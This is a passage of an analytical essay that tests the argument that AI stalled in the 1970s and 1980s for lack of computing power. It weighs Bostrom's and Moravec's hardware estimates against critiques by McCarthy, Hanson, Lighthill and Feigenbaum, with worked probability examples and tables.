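# Whether AI failed in the 1970s for lack of hardware, and what human-level computing power changes

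## The argument from weak hardware and what it would prove

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make computers do what people need intelligence to do. Most accounts date it from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of its aims from the beginning was to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. The founders thought such a machine was near. Herbert Simon, a leading founder, wrongly predicted in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a harshly critical review of the field. In the same year the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon agency that was the field's most generous funder, from paying for research without a direct military use. A second boom came in the 1980s with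 "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but it had also collapsed by the end of the decade.

Researchers and historians still disagree about why AI failed in the 1970s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) argued that the computers of the period were so weak that nobody could have succeeded with them. He concluded that if weak computers made the failure inevitable, it is a poor guide to what will happen on powerful ones.

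"Stagnation" is a misleading word for what went wrong, because the number of people doing AI grew. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, made this case in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's review came out and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in the same magazine, Haigh argued that the real slump began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades. Bostrom's "seventies and eighties" therefore include a growing profession, a boom and a crash. The hardware argument works best as an explanation of why no machine in that whole period had anything like general intelligence.

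### Units of computing power

Operations per second (ops) measure how many elementary calculations a computer does each second. Much of the older literature uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. One MIPS is 10^6 ops, and one teraops (Tops) is a million times more, 10^12 ops. Equating instructions with operations is imprecise, since one instruction on one machine may do the work of several on another, but the argument concerns factors of millions, so some imprecision is acceptable.

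A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Here, the number of FLOP measures the total work in a computation, regardless of speed. A computer that does 10^15 FLOP a second does 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A computer a thousand times slower could do the same work in about thirty years.

These are the speeds Bostrom worked with, together with one he added in a postscript of 2005:

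| Computer or estimate | Operations per second | Compared with 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers available to AI researchers, 1970s and 1980s | 10^6 | one hundred-millionth |
| Personal computer, 1997 | 10^8 | one millionth |
| Fastest supercomputer, December 1997 | 1.5 × 10^12 | about 1/67 |
| Human brain, low estimate | 10^14 | equal |
| Blue Gene/L, fastest supercomputer of 2005 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 2.6 times |
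| Human brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 1,000 times |

A computer of 10^6 ops, as in the first row, would need a little over three years to do what the brain does in one second if the brain runs at 10^14 ops, and about three thousand years on the high estimate. Researchers could not have run a human-level program very slowly and waited for the answer, because the computer would also have had too little memory. Bostrom observed that computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, which would have given this one about a megabyte, not enough to hold the program.

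### Bostrom's argument in five premises

The argument takes up one short passage of the paper, under the heading "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success". Its central claim is historical and unqualified: "The hardware was simply not powerful enough."

1. Human-level performance needs at least about 10^14 ops, and possibly as much as 10^17.
2. In the 1970s and 1980s AI researchers had about 10^6 ops.
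3. So the attempt to build human-level AI could not have succeeded at that time.
4. This shortage of computing power was the cause of the stagnation.
5. Human-equivalent hardware is coming, that is, a computer whose speed and memory match an estimate of what the brain does, whatever software it runs.

Therefore, once that hardware arrives, the cause of the stagnation will be gone.

Premise 1 rests on estimates of the brain's processing power, and premise 2 rests on the roboticist Hans Moravec's account of shrinking research budgets. Both have difficulties, but if we assume for now that the two numbers are right, does premise 3 follow from them?

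The argument from weak hardware works only if the estimate of the brain's processing power is also a minimum for every other way of being intelligent. The human brain proves that a certain amount of processing, organised in the right way, is sufficient for human intelligence, but not that this much is necessary. Bostrom allowed that very advanced optimisation might lower the requirement, and judged only that it would "probably" not fall below about 10^14 ops. He left out that "probably" when he concluded that the early project "couldn't possibly have succeeded". He left it out again in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), where he restated the argument and put the early machines below the level of a cockroach.

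John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who had built up its laboratory at Stanford, rejected premise 3 outright. Asked in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) whether computers were fast enough to be intelligent, he answered that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He thought that whenever a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to do what a person does, its programmers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. He gave the example of chess programs, which had reached grandmaster level by substituting calculation for understanding. He believed a better understanding would let them play as well with far less calculation.

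McCarthy offered this as his opinion, without calculations to support it. For premise 3 to be false, the estimate in premise 1 has to be too high by a factor of about a hundred million, and a program that needed so little computing power would be remarkable. Such a program is logically possible, though, and measuring brains can't rule it out. Premise 3 is therefore best read as the claim that success was very unlikely on the machines of the time. The argument keeps most of its usefulness with this weaker premise.

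The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is shakier. Premise 3 explains why nobody built a human-level machine, but not why there was so little progress toward one, since a field with weak computers might still have improved steadily within their limits. Bostrom noticed this gap and filled it with Moravec's account that researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades while computers in general improved. Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2 being true of the whole period, not just of one or two bad years.

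The paper states premise 5 in two ways. In the main text the cause of the failure "will then no longer be present", where "then" refers to the arrival of human-equivalent hardware. In the conclusion it "is no longer present". The main text is correct, because at the end of 1997 the fastest supercomputer fell short of even the low estimate by a factor of 67, and an ordinary personal computer fell short by a factor of a million. Only the long standstill at 10^6 ops had ended by then. A factor of 67 is about six doublings. Assuming that speeds would double every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected hardware to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. He added that it might take up to another decade before people working on general AI could use such machines. His forecast for the low estimate was accurate, as Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 ops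 by October 2005.

### One failure, several causes

Premise 4 refers to "the" cause, which matters because a failure can have more than one sufficient cause. A car with an empty tank and no engine does not move. The lack of fuel is enough to explain this, and it is true that the car could not have moved without fuel. But the lack of an engine is also enough to explain it, so filling the tank would remove one complete explanation and the car still would not move.

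AI in the 1970s may have been in that position, lacking both powerful enough machines and the right programs. Premise 3 is compatible with this, because it is only the claim that the hardware alone was enough to prevent success. Premise 4 also suggests that better hardware would have changed the outcome. Establishing that would require evidence that researchers had the other ingredients or would soon have found them, which the two numbers in premises 1 and 2 can't provide, however accurate they are.

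The empty tank also hides the state of the engine. Someone who knows that the tank is empty and sees the car standing still has learned nothing about what is under the bonnet. It would be a mistake to conclude that the engine is missing. It would be just as much a mistake to conclude that the engine is fine. Here two conclusions come apart that discussions of the hardware argument often run together:

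- The **weak conclusion** is that AI's past failure is little or no evidence against its future success.
- The **strong conclusion** is that AI can be expected to succeed once human-equivalent hardware exists.

Premise 3 directly supports the weak conclusion, whether or not premise 4 is true. If the project was bound to fail for lack of hardware, it doesn't matter how many other things would also have made it fail. The strong conclusion depends on the engine.

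### How much a failure proves

An example with invented numbers makes the weak conclusion more exact. Suppose someone in 1970 thinks it 50% likely that the software problem is tractable, meaning that good researchers with adequate computers would have a fair chance of solving it. If nobody has built a human-level machine by 1990, how far should this person lower that estimate?

If weak hardware made failure certain, the failure of AI in the 1970s should not lower confidence that the problem was tractable. The researchers would have failed whether or not it was tractable, so their failure is not evidence either way.

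Now suppose instead that there was a 20% chance that the hardware was good enough after all, and that in that case the researchers would have found tractable software 60% of the time. If the problem was tractable, their chance of success was 20% of 60%, which is 12%, and their chance of failure was 88%. If it was not tractable, they were certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

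(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44 / 0.94 ≈ 0.47.

Two decades of failure have lowered the estimate from 50% to 47%. The realistic form of the weak conclusion is therefore that the failure is evidence, but only slight evidence. The "couldn't possibly" in premise 3 is also stronger than Bostrom needed, since a one-in-five chance that he was wrong about the hardware lowers the estimate by only three points.

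The estimate depends on there being only a small chance that the old machines were fast enough. If that chance is 50%, the estimate falls to 41%. If it is 100%, as McCarthy believed, and the other numbers stay the same, the estimate falls to 29%. McCarthy's view places much more of the blame for the failure on the programmers than on their computers. He accepted something like this himself. He thought that human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas and that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive.

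The failure of AI in the 1970s is also weak evidence that the hardware was inadequate. With the same numbers, and if the two questions are independent, it lowers the chance that the machines were good enough from 20% to about 15%. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the computers were too weak, and almost all the support for premise 3 has to come from the comparison with the brain.

Davidson later applied this idea to actual dates in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He estimated how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2036, given only that people had been trying for some time without success. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, starting with a guess for the first year and lowering it after each failure.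 In his usual version, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 120 after 20 failures and 1 in 164 after 64.

The result then depends on when the counting starts, a date Davidson called the regime start-time. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) explained it as the time before which failure to develop AGI is not useful evidence about later chances. The obvious choice is 1956. Davidson also considered 2000, among other dates, as roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer comparable with the brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second. Premise 3 is in effect an argument for the later date, because if nobody could have succeeded before about 2000, the earlier years were not real trials. The choice changes his figures for AGI by 2036 as follows.

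| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

These figures are long out of date as forecasts. They reflect the position at the end of 2020, and Davidson deliberately left out everything known about what AI systems could do. The difference between the columns is surprisingly small. Someone who expected from the start that AGI would take centuries would learn little from a few decades without it, so blaming weak hardware for those decades barely changes that person's estimate. Davidson concluded that the failure to date was not strong evidence for a low probability, even when the count begins in 1956. A probability much below 5% would have to come mainly from a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands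 of years.

The hardware argument matters most to optimists. Davidson dismissed a first-year chance of one half as implausibly high, but it is in the spirit of Simon's prediction. With that starting value, the formula gives a 20% chance by 2036 when counting from 1956, and 43% when counting from 2000. So the weak conclusion holds for nearly everyone, but people who had expected quick success need the hardware argument to reach it.

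The hardware argument does not, however, improve those people's record as forecasters. Simon made his prediction knowing what the computers of 1960 were like. If Bostrom is right, Simon underestimated the computing power that intelligence takes by a factor of many millions. That is a reason to be wary of confident dates from AI researchers, but it has no bearing on whether human-level AI is possible.

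The weak conclusion also does not cover everything that happened in those decades. The numbers above concern the failure of AI as a whole, but researchers tried many particular things and learned from them, sometimes on problems small enough for the machines they had. The best-known program of the early 1970s was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at MIT. It answered typed English questions about a simulated table with coloured blocks on it, and carried out instructions to move them. According to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the famous sample conversation had followed a careful script, and that the program never worked reliably even within its world of blocks. Because that world was tiny and the machines of the time could run the program, this disappointment is evidence about the methods, and a shortage of ops for simulating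 a human brain does not obviously explain it.

### What the strong conclusion needs

The weak conclusion falls far short of the strong one, as the same invented numbers illustrate. If weak hardware made the early failure certain, that failure doesn't change the 50% chance that the software problem is tractable. Suppose researchers now have all the hardware they could want and, as before, a 60% chance of finding the software if the problem is tractable. Their chance of success is 60% of 50%, or 30%. It was zero without the hardware, so the hardware makes a large difference, but failure is still more than twice as likely as success. If success also needs another ingredient, and the chance of having it is 80%, the chance of success drops to 24%.

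Every missing ingredient has this effect, and premises 1 to 5 cover only one. Anyone who expects success as soon as the hardware arrives must also expect the other ingredients to be in place by then or to follow quickly.

Bostrom wrote that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of insects, and that they also achieved roughly the intelligence of insects. If this were true, it would suggest that programmers were already getting about as much intelligence from their machines as the hardware allowed. Software would then have kept up with hardware, and better machines would have been the only thing missing.

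He gave no measurement for the comparison, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. The programs of the time were nothing like insects. MYCIN, an expert system of 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, and by McCarthy's account it outperformed medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. But it had no representation of patients, hospitals or death. McCarthy wrote that some computer programs could do things children don't manage until their teens, but still lacked abilities that every two-year-old has. Such uneven abilities cannot be placed on a scale from insect to human. They fit better with McCarthy's own explanation that programs could do whatever their designers had understood well enough to write down.

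Bostrom claimed only the weak conclusion, as the heading of his passage indicates. "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware," he wrote in the same paper, using "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In a long section on software, he proposed copying the brain's way of learning, and thought neuroscientists might know enough to do this in about fifteen years, a figure he called a wild guess. In the restatement of 2000, he listed software, hardware and input/output mechanisms as requirements for an effective AI, and granted that the problem might turn out to be too hard for humans ever to solve. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he answered a critic who had accused him of treating processing speed as a measure of intelligence. He said he had used it only to estimate what hardware a copy of human cognition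 would need, and that the software problem seemed harder than the hardware problem.

In a March 2008 postscript to the original paper, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, all things considered. The abstract had promised to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the century, but he explained that he had chosen the word "case" with care and that one could also outline a case against. On the low estimate, the necessary hardware had already existed for more than two years when he wrote the postscript. His estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with a belief that enough hardware would bring success.

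In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, bet money on something much closer to the strong conclusion when it began its Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of military AI whose showpieces included a self-driving vehicle. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the programme rested on the assumption that existing methods in expert systems, language understanding and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers improved. DARPA paid for better computers as well. Speech recognition went well, but most of the rest disappointed, and the agency gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. If premise 2 is right, the programme did not test the strong conclusion, because AI researchers in 1987 still had only about a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed.

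## The claim that AI research was stuck at one MIPS

Premises 2 and 4 of the hardware argument rest on Moravec's history of the computers that AI researchers had. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed close to 1 MIPS.

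He attributed this to funding. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government continued to give AI moderate support in case it suddenly succeeded. Military funding fell when the Vietnam War ended, and the laboratories made do with ageing PDP-10 computers for most of the 1970s. Funding grew in the 1980s, but more research groups shared it, so they bought small machines.

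Moravec gave rough prices for this decline in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*. A typical AI computer cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. As computing became cheaper, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The field ended up with far more computers, but each program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

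By the 1990s much AI work ran on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Prices had little further to fall, so AI programs began to get the full benefit of faster chips. Moravec put the computing power available to them at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and he linked new abilities to this increase. In vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In 1980 Stanford's robot Cart had needed five hours to cover 30 metres, as he recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). In the 1990s robot vehicles drove across countries, mostly unaided.

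He also cited EQP, a theorem-proving program that in 1996 settled a conjecture in algebra after mathematicians had failed for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

But methods also changed in those years, so it is hard to credit the hardware alone. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Moravec's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, used a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It also learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec thought faster machines had caused the shift to learning, because a carefully handmade program did best at 1 MIPS but a program at 100 MIPS had too many settings to adjust by hand. That is plausible, but Sphinx II still needed the recordings and a method of learning from them.

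### Was it really one MIPS?

The economist William Nordhaus collected the speeds and prices of computers in *The Progress of Computing*. He measured speed in millions of standard operations per second, which is close enough to MIPS here. Several entries, including those for the PDP-10 and the Cray-1, appear to come from Moravec's own list, so they cannot independently confirm his figures. They can still be used to compare the machines AI researchers had with the fastest ones available.

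| Typical AI computer | MIPS | Supercomputer of about that date | MIPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 (1964) | 0.17 | CDC 6600 (1964) | 35 | about 200 |
| PDP-10 (1968) | 0.66 | CDC 7600 (1969) | 26 | about 40 |
| KL-10 (1975) | 2.3 | Cray-1 (1976) | 150 | about 65 |
| Sun-3 (1986) | 2.1 | Cray-2 (1985) | 820 | about 390 |

Any one of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Nordhaus rated the CDC 7600 below its slower predecessor, the CDC 6600, because he used different formulas for the two. He rated the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer of the late 1970s, at 6.4, while the reference list *Millions of instructions per second* has it at exactly 1.

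With that caution, 1 MIPS is a fair round number for 1968 to 1986, but it is too high for the early 1960s and too low for the end of the 1980s. In 1987 the 10 MIPS Sun-4 cost $10,000, the same as a Sun-3 the year before. Moravec wrote that good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when "widely available computers reached 10 MIPS". The standstill therefore lasted closer to twenty years than thirty, though those twenty years cover most of the period Bostrom was writing about.

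The figure also measures computing power per machine, not per researcher. Researchers in the 1970s shared their computers, and *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) estimates that sharing left each user about a tenth of the machine. A researcher with a workstation in 1986 had at least ten times that. But the largest program that anyone could run with a whole machine to itself had not grown.

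None of this weakens premise 2 much, because a tenfold error is small compared with a shortfall of a hundred million times. Premise 3, that nobody could have built human-level AI at the time, hardly depends on the account of budgets, since even a $10 million Cray-1 fell short of 10^14 ops by a factor of about 670,000. The budgets matter mainly for premise 4.

### Why weak computers might slow research

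Moravec came to his view through robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he recalled working on stereoscopic vision at Stanford in the early 1970s, and finding the PDP-10 hopelessly too slow to do even that in real time. His essay of 1976 put the gap between such computers and the human nervous system at about a million times. (He later raised it to a hundred million, using a comparison between the retina and robot vision programs.)

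The essay's main argument is an analogy with aviation. An aeroplane with a weak engine has to be almost perfectly designed to leave the ground, but a strong engine will lift even a clumsy design, and its builders can then learn from flying it. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. He argued that AI researchers with weak computers were searching for efficient methods that might not exist, instead of trying inefficient ones and improving them.

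This is a claim about experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas before they build a final system. It gives a reason why weak machines would hold back progress and not just final success, which the step from premise 3 to premise 4 lacked. Moravec thought so few colleagues agreed with him because they feared that admitting the shortage would make AI look impractical and cost them funding, and because the leading figures wanted to discover laws of intelligence, as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on engineering.

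McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. From Moravec's own estimates, McCarthy calculated that a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 could do it in about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to show it working slowly on a single picture.

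This is a good objection to the idea that the methods were ready and only the machines were missing, but a weaker one to the argument about experiments. At nine hours a picture, a researcher with sole use of the machine can run fewer than three trials a day, which is a slow way to find out which methods work. McCarthy called the claim about known solutions "simply false", but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power.

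### Chess as the comparison case

Chess comes closest to a test of whether hardware held AI back, because chess programs had fast computers during the same decades. Moravec calls it the "major visible exception" to the stall. A winning chess machine was excellent publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent their best computers or paid for special ones. By Moravec's figures, the best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The number of positions the machines could explore rose ten-million-fold.

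Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's chess chips. Deep Blue had about 1,000 MIPS for any other purpose.

Chess programs improved steadily while, according to Moravec, the rest of AI stood still, and they had hardware that the rest of AI lacked. But chess had other advantages. The sponsors brought talented programmers and chip designers as well as computers, and Moravec credited "a handful of good ideas" along with the speed. Programmers have since tried to separate the effects of ideas and speed by running modern chess programs on old machines. Most importantly, chess has fixed rules, and researchers already had a method, searching through possible moves, that turned extra speed into better play. Nobody in 1975 had a method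 like that for understanding English. Chess is good evidence that hardware determines how fast a field progresses once it has such a method, but it doesn't show how many other parts of AI had one.

Moravec named two more exceptions, oil exploration and the analysis of spy satellite images, where AI programs also had access to the largest computers. He said the results were closely held secrets, so these cases add little evidence.

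### Hanson's objections

In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson raised several objections with Moravec, and *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) records their exchange. Hanson first asked whose computer determines the field's progress. If it is the median researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up greatly by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the largest machine that any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to say how large that was. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990.

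Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a serious supercomputer. Even the few millions spent on the field over decades, pooled together, would not have bought and maintained one. A lesser reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students they didn't need one.

He had tried the Connection Machine himself. A handful of AI laboratories received a version with 4,096 processors, and in 1992 he spent a sabbatical at its maker, Thinking Machines, trying to fit his robot mapping program onto one. He tried about half a dozen arrangements, but passing data between processors took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation already gave him 20. Other users had the same trouble, he said, and the machines in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. This supports his claim that the largest usable machine was not much larger than the typical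 one. It also shows that a raw speed rating can mean little if the program doesn't suit the machine.

Moravec calculated that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times the computing power, equal to about seven years of growth if power doubles every year. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that a tenth of the money, shared among a hundredth of the researchers, would still leave each of them with ten times as much. He argued that by Moravec's own logic the field should still progress faster, and asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan.

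Moravec, the strongest advocate of the hardware explanation, denied that a few researchers with human-equivalent hardware could go straight on to human-level AI. If someone dumped 100 teraops on them overnight, he wrote, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". That figure, 10^14 ops, is his own estimate of the human brain's computing power and the lower of Bostrom's estimates. He maintained only that computer power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the day.

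Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown progress keeping pace with hardware in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they believed computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge to be encoded. Fields known to depend on hardware will naturally keep pace with it, so Moravec's examples don't show whether the other fields do too.

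Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs teraops of processing as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec never quite answered. He agreed that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, which in effect meant that AI lacked data as well as hardware. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would do that work.

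Another reader, David Villa, asked why nobody bought a supercomputer for AI research. Moravec said it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and too few people thought AI was likely to repay the money. This complicates premise 4. By his account, funding fell partly because early programs had disappointed their sponsors, so the weak hardware of the 1970s was partly a result of AI's failures. Weak hardware may also have caused the first disappointments, but the flat line at 1 MIPS doesn't show which came first.

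### A thousand researchers or ten

A few days into the exchange, Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that a computer with its support costs the same, and that this computer provides 100 MIPS in year 1. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times more, and that computing power for a given price doubles every year. A million is about twenty doublings, so an ordinary researcher's computer is powerful enough in year 20.

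He then supposed that the field dismissed some of its 1,000 researchers and divided the same computer budget among the rest. If each has *m* times the ordinary amount of computing, the wait is log₂(10^6/*m*) years, which he rounded. The last column below, which he did not calculate, multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

| Researchers | Computing for each | Hardware sufficient in | Researcher-years by then |
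|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 × | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 × | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 × | year 14 | 140 |

Dismissing 99% of the field would give the remaining ten researchers the same hardware only six years sooner, because computing power was doubling every year anyway. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would gain them about one more year. But the available labour would fall by a factor of about 140, so each of the ten would have to be that much more productive to make all the discoveries that the thousand made. Moravec thought this impossible because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

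Moravec's model tacitly assumes that progress depends on the largest program one researcher can run. Total spending on computers is the same in all four rows, so in any given year the field has the same total computing power, and the rows differ only in how concentrated it is. If progress depends instead on how many experiments the whole field can run, concentrating the computing power gains nothing. By that measure, the field also wasn't stuck from 1960 to 1990, since the number of AI computers grew enormously.

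Hanson called the model a start, but said it didn't specify how many trials the discovery of AI would take, what each would cost, or how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. A production function would be better still. This is the economist's term for a formula that gives output from inputs, in this case successful trials per year from researchers and MIPS. One could use it to work out the best plan. He added that if adding researchers never made them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

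In terms of this formula, premise 4 requires that extra MIPS in 1975 would have greatly increased the rate of discovery, and that no other shortage would soon have become the limit. Moravec made a good case for the first part in vision and robotics, based on his own experience with programs that took hours to process a scene. He had a much weaker case for reasoning and language. In *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), he called the belief that existing hardware was sufficient "preposterous for sensing", but allowed that it "can seem plausible for reasoning", which most of the field had been working on.

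## Other explanations of the stagnation

Most of the people who worked on reasoning and language in the 1970s blamed the stagnation on their methods, their programs' lack of knowledge, or a shortage of good ideas or money, and few blamed their computers. Bostrom's explanation, premise 4, is that weak hardware caused the stagnation. If that is right, progress should have picked up sharply if every AI laboratory had received a computer a thousand times faster than its PDP-10 in 1975. Most of the other explanations imply that it would not have.

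### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, spent two months reading and asking questions before he wrote his review. Britain's Science Research Council published it with four replies by other scientists in a collection known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments.

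Many AI programs of the time solved problems by search. Such a program lists the possible first steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, and so on until it reaches a goal or runs out of time. With 10 options at every step, there are 100 sequences of two steps, 1,000 of three and a million of six. With *b* options at each of *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* sequences. A computer *k* times faster can examine *k* times as many sequences in the same time, but this extends the search by only log *k* / log *b* steps.

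| Options at each step | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | 100,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
| 35 (a typical chess position) | 1.9 steps | 3.9 steps | 5.2 steps |
| 1,000 | 1 step | 2 steps | 2.7 steps |

In chess a step is one move by one player, so a machine a thousand times faster can search about two moves further ahead. The last column shows the increase that would have taken researchers from 10^6 to 10^14 ops. Lighthill wrote of theorem-proving programs that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If he was right, this increase would have let researchers in 1975 search a few steps further before they stalled again.

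The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much a few extra steps matter, and it assumes that the program searches blindly, which chess programs did not do. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy described alpha-beta, a shortcut he had proposed in the 1950s. If a player sees that the opponent could answer a move by capturing the queen, the player can reject that move without working out the opponent's other replies. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about the square root, which doubles the depth a program can reach. A thousandfold increase in speed then adds nearly four moves in chess, and the ten-million-fold increase that Moravec described adds about nine. That extra depth, along with some good ideas, took chess programs from beginner to world champion.

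Combinatorial explosion means that progress through speed alone takes large increases in computing power, but it is still possible. The explosion is a much bigger obstacle when there are thousands of options at each step, or when the program cannot determine whether a step has brought it closer to the goal.

Lighthill also thought the computers of the day were inadequate. He listed "limitations of computer power" among the reasons why researchers kept to chessboards and toy blocks. He wrote that a large computer with very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for SHRDLU to hold a slow conversation about its table-top, and he found it discouraging how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart. Moravec could have used all of this as evidence for his own case. But unlike Moravec, Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to cancel any gain in computer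 power as soon as someone tried a larger subject.

AI researchers replied that they had already known about the combinatorial explosion. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote in his reply to Lighthill that AI would be a dull subject if computers could achieve intelligence through huge random searches. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that a "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing the explosion. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. This rule is not always right, but it saves looking at every road in the country. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

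Needham's rule works because whoever wrote it knew something about British railways. Lighthill had likewise noticed that AI programs in general worked only when their programmers had put in a lot of detailed human knowledge of the subject. He counted this as another disappointment, since it ended the hope of a general method. Others in the field thought it was the most important thing they had learned.

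### Programs that knew too little

Edward Feigenbaum, who led a group at Stanford that built expert systems, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and "only very secondarily" from its method of reasoning. One of his examples was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests for patients with suspected lung disease. It consisted of 55 rules of the form "if these measurements, then this diagnosis" and a simple reasoning program borrowed from MYCIN. The reasoning program worked backwards from a possible diagnosis, looking for rules and measurements that would support it.

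Feigenbaum's colleagues obtained the rules by going through 100 cases with a lung specialist. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 weeks of their own time. They then tested PUFF on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses matched the specialist's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how exact a match they required.

Dendral, an older program from the same group, allows a direct comparison between knowledge and speed. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many structures Dendral had to consider for a compound with the formula C20H43N as it was given more information.

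| Information added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
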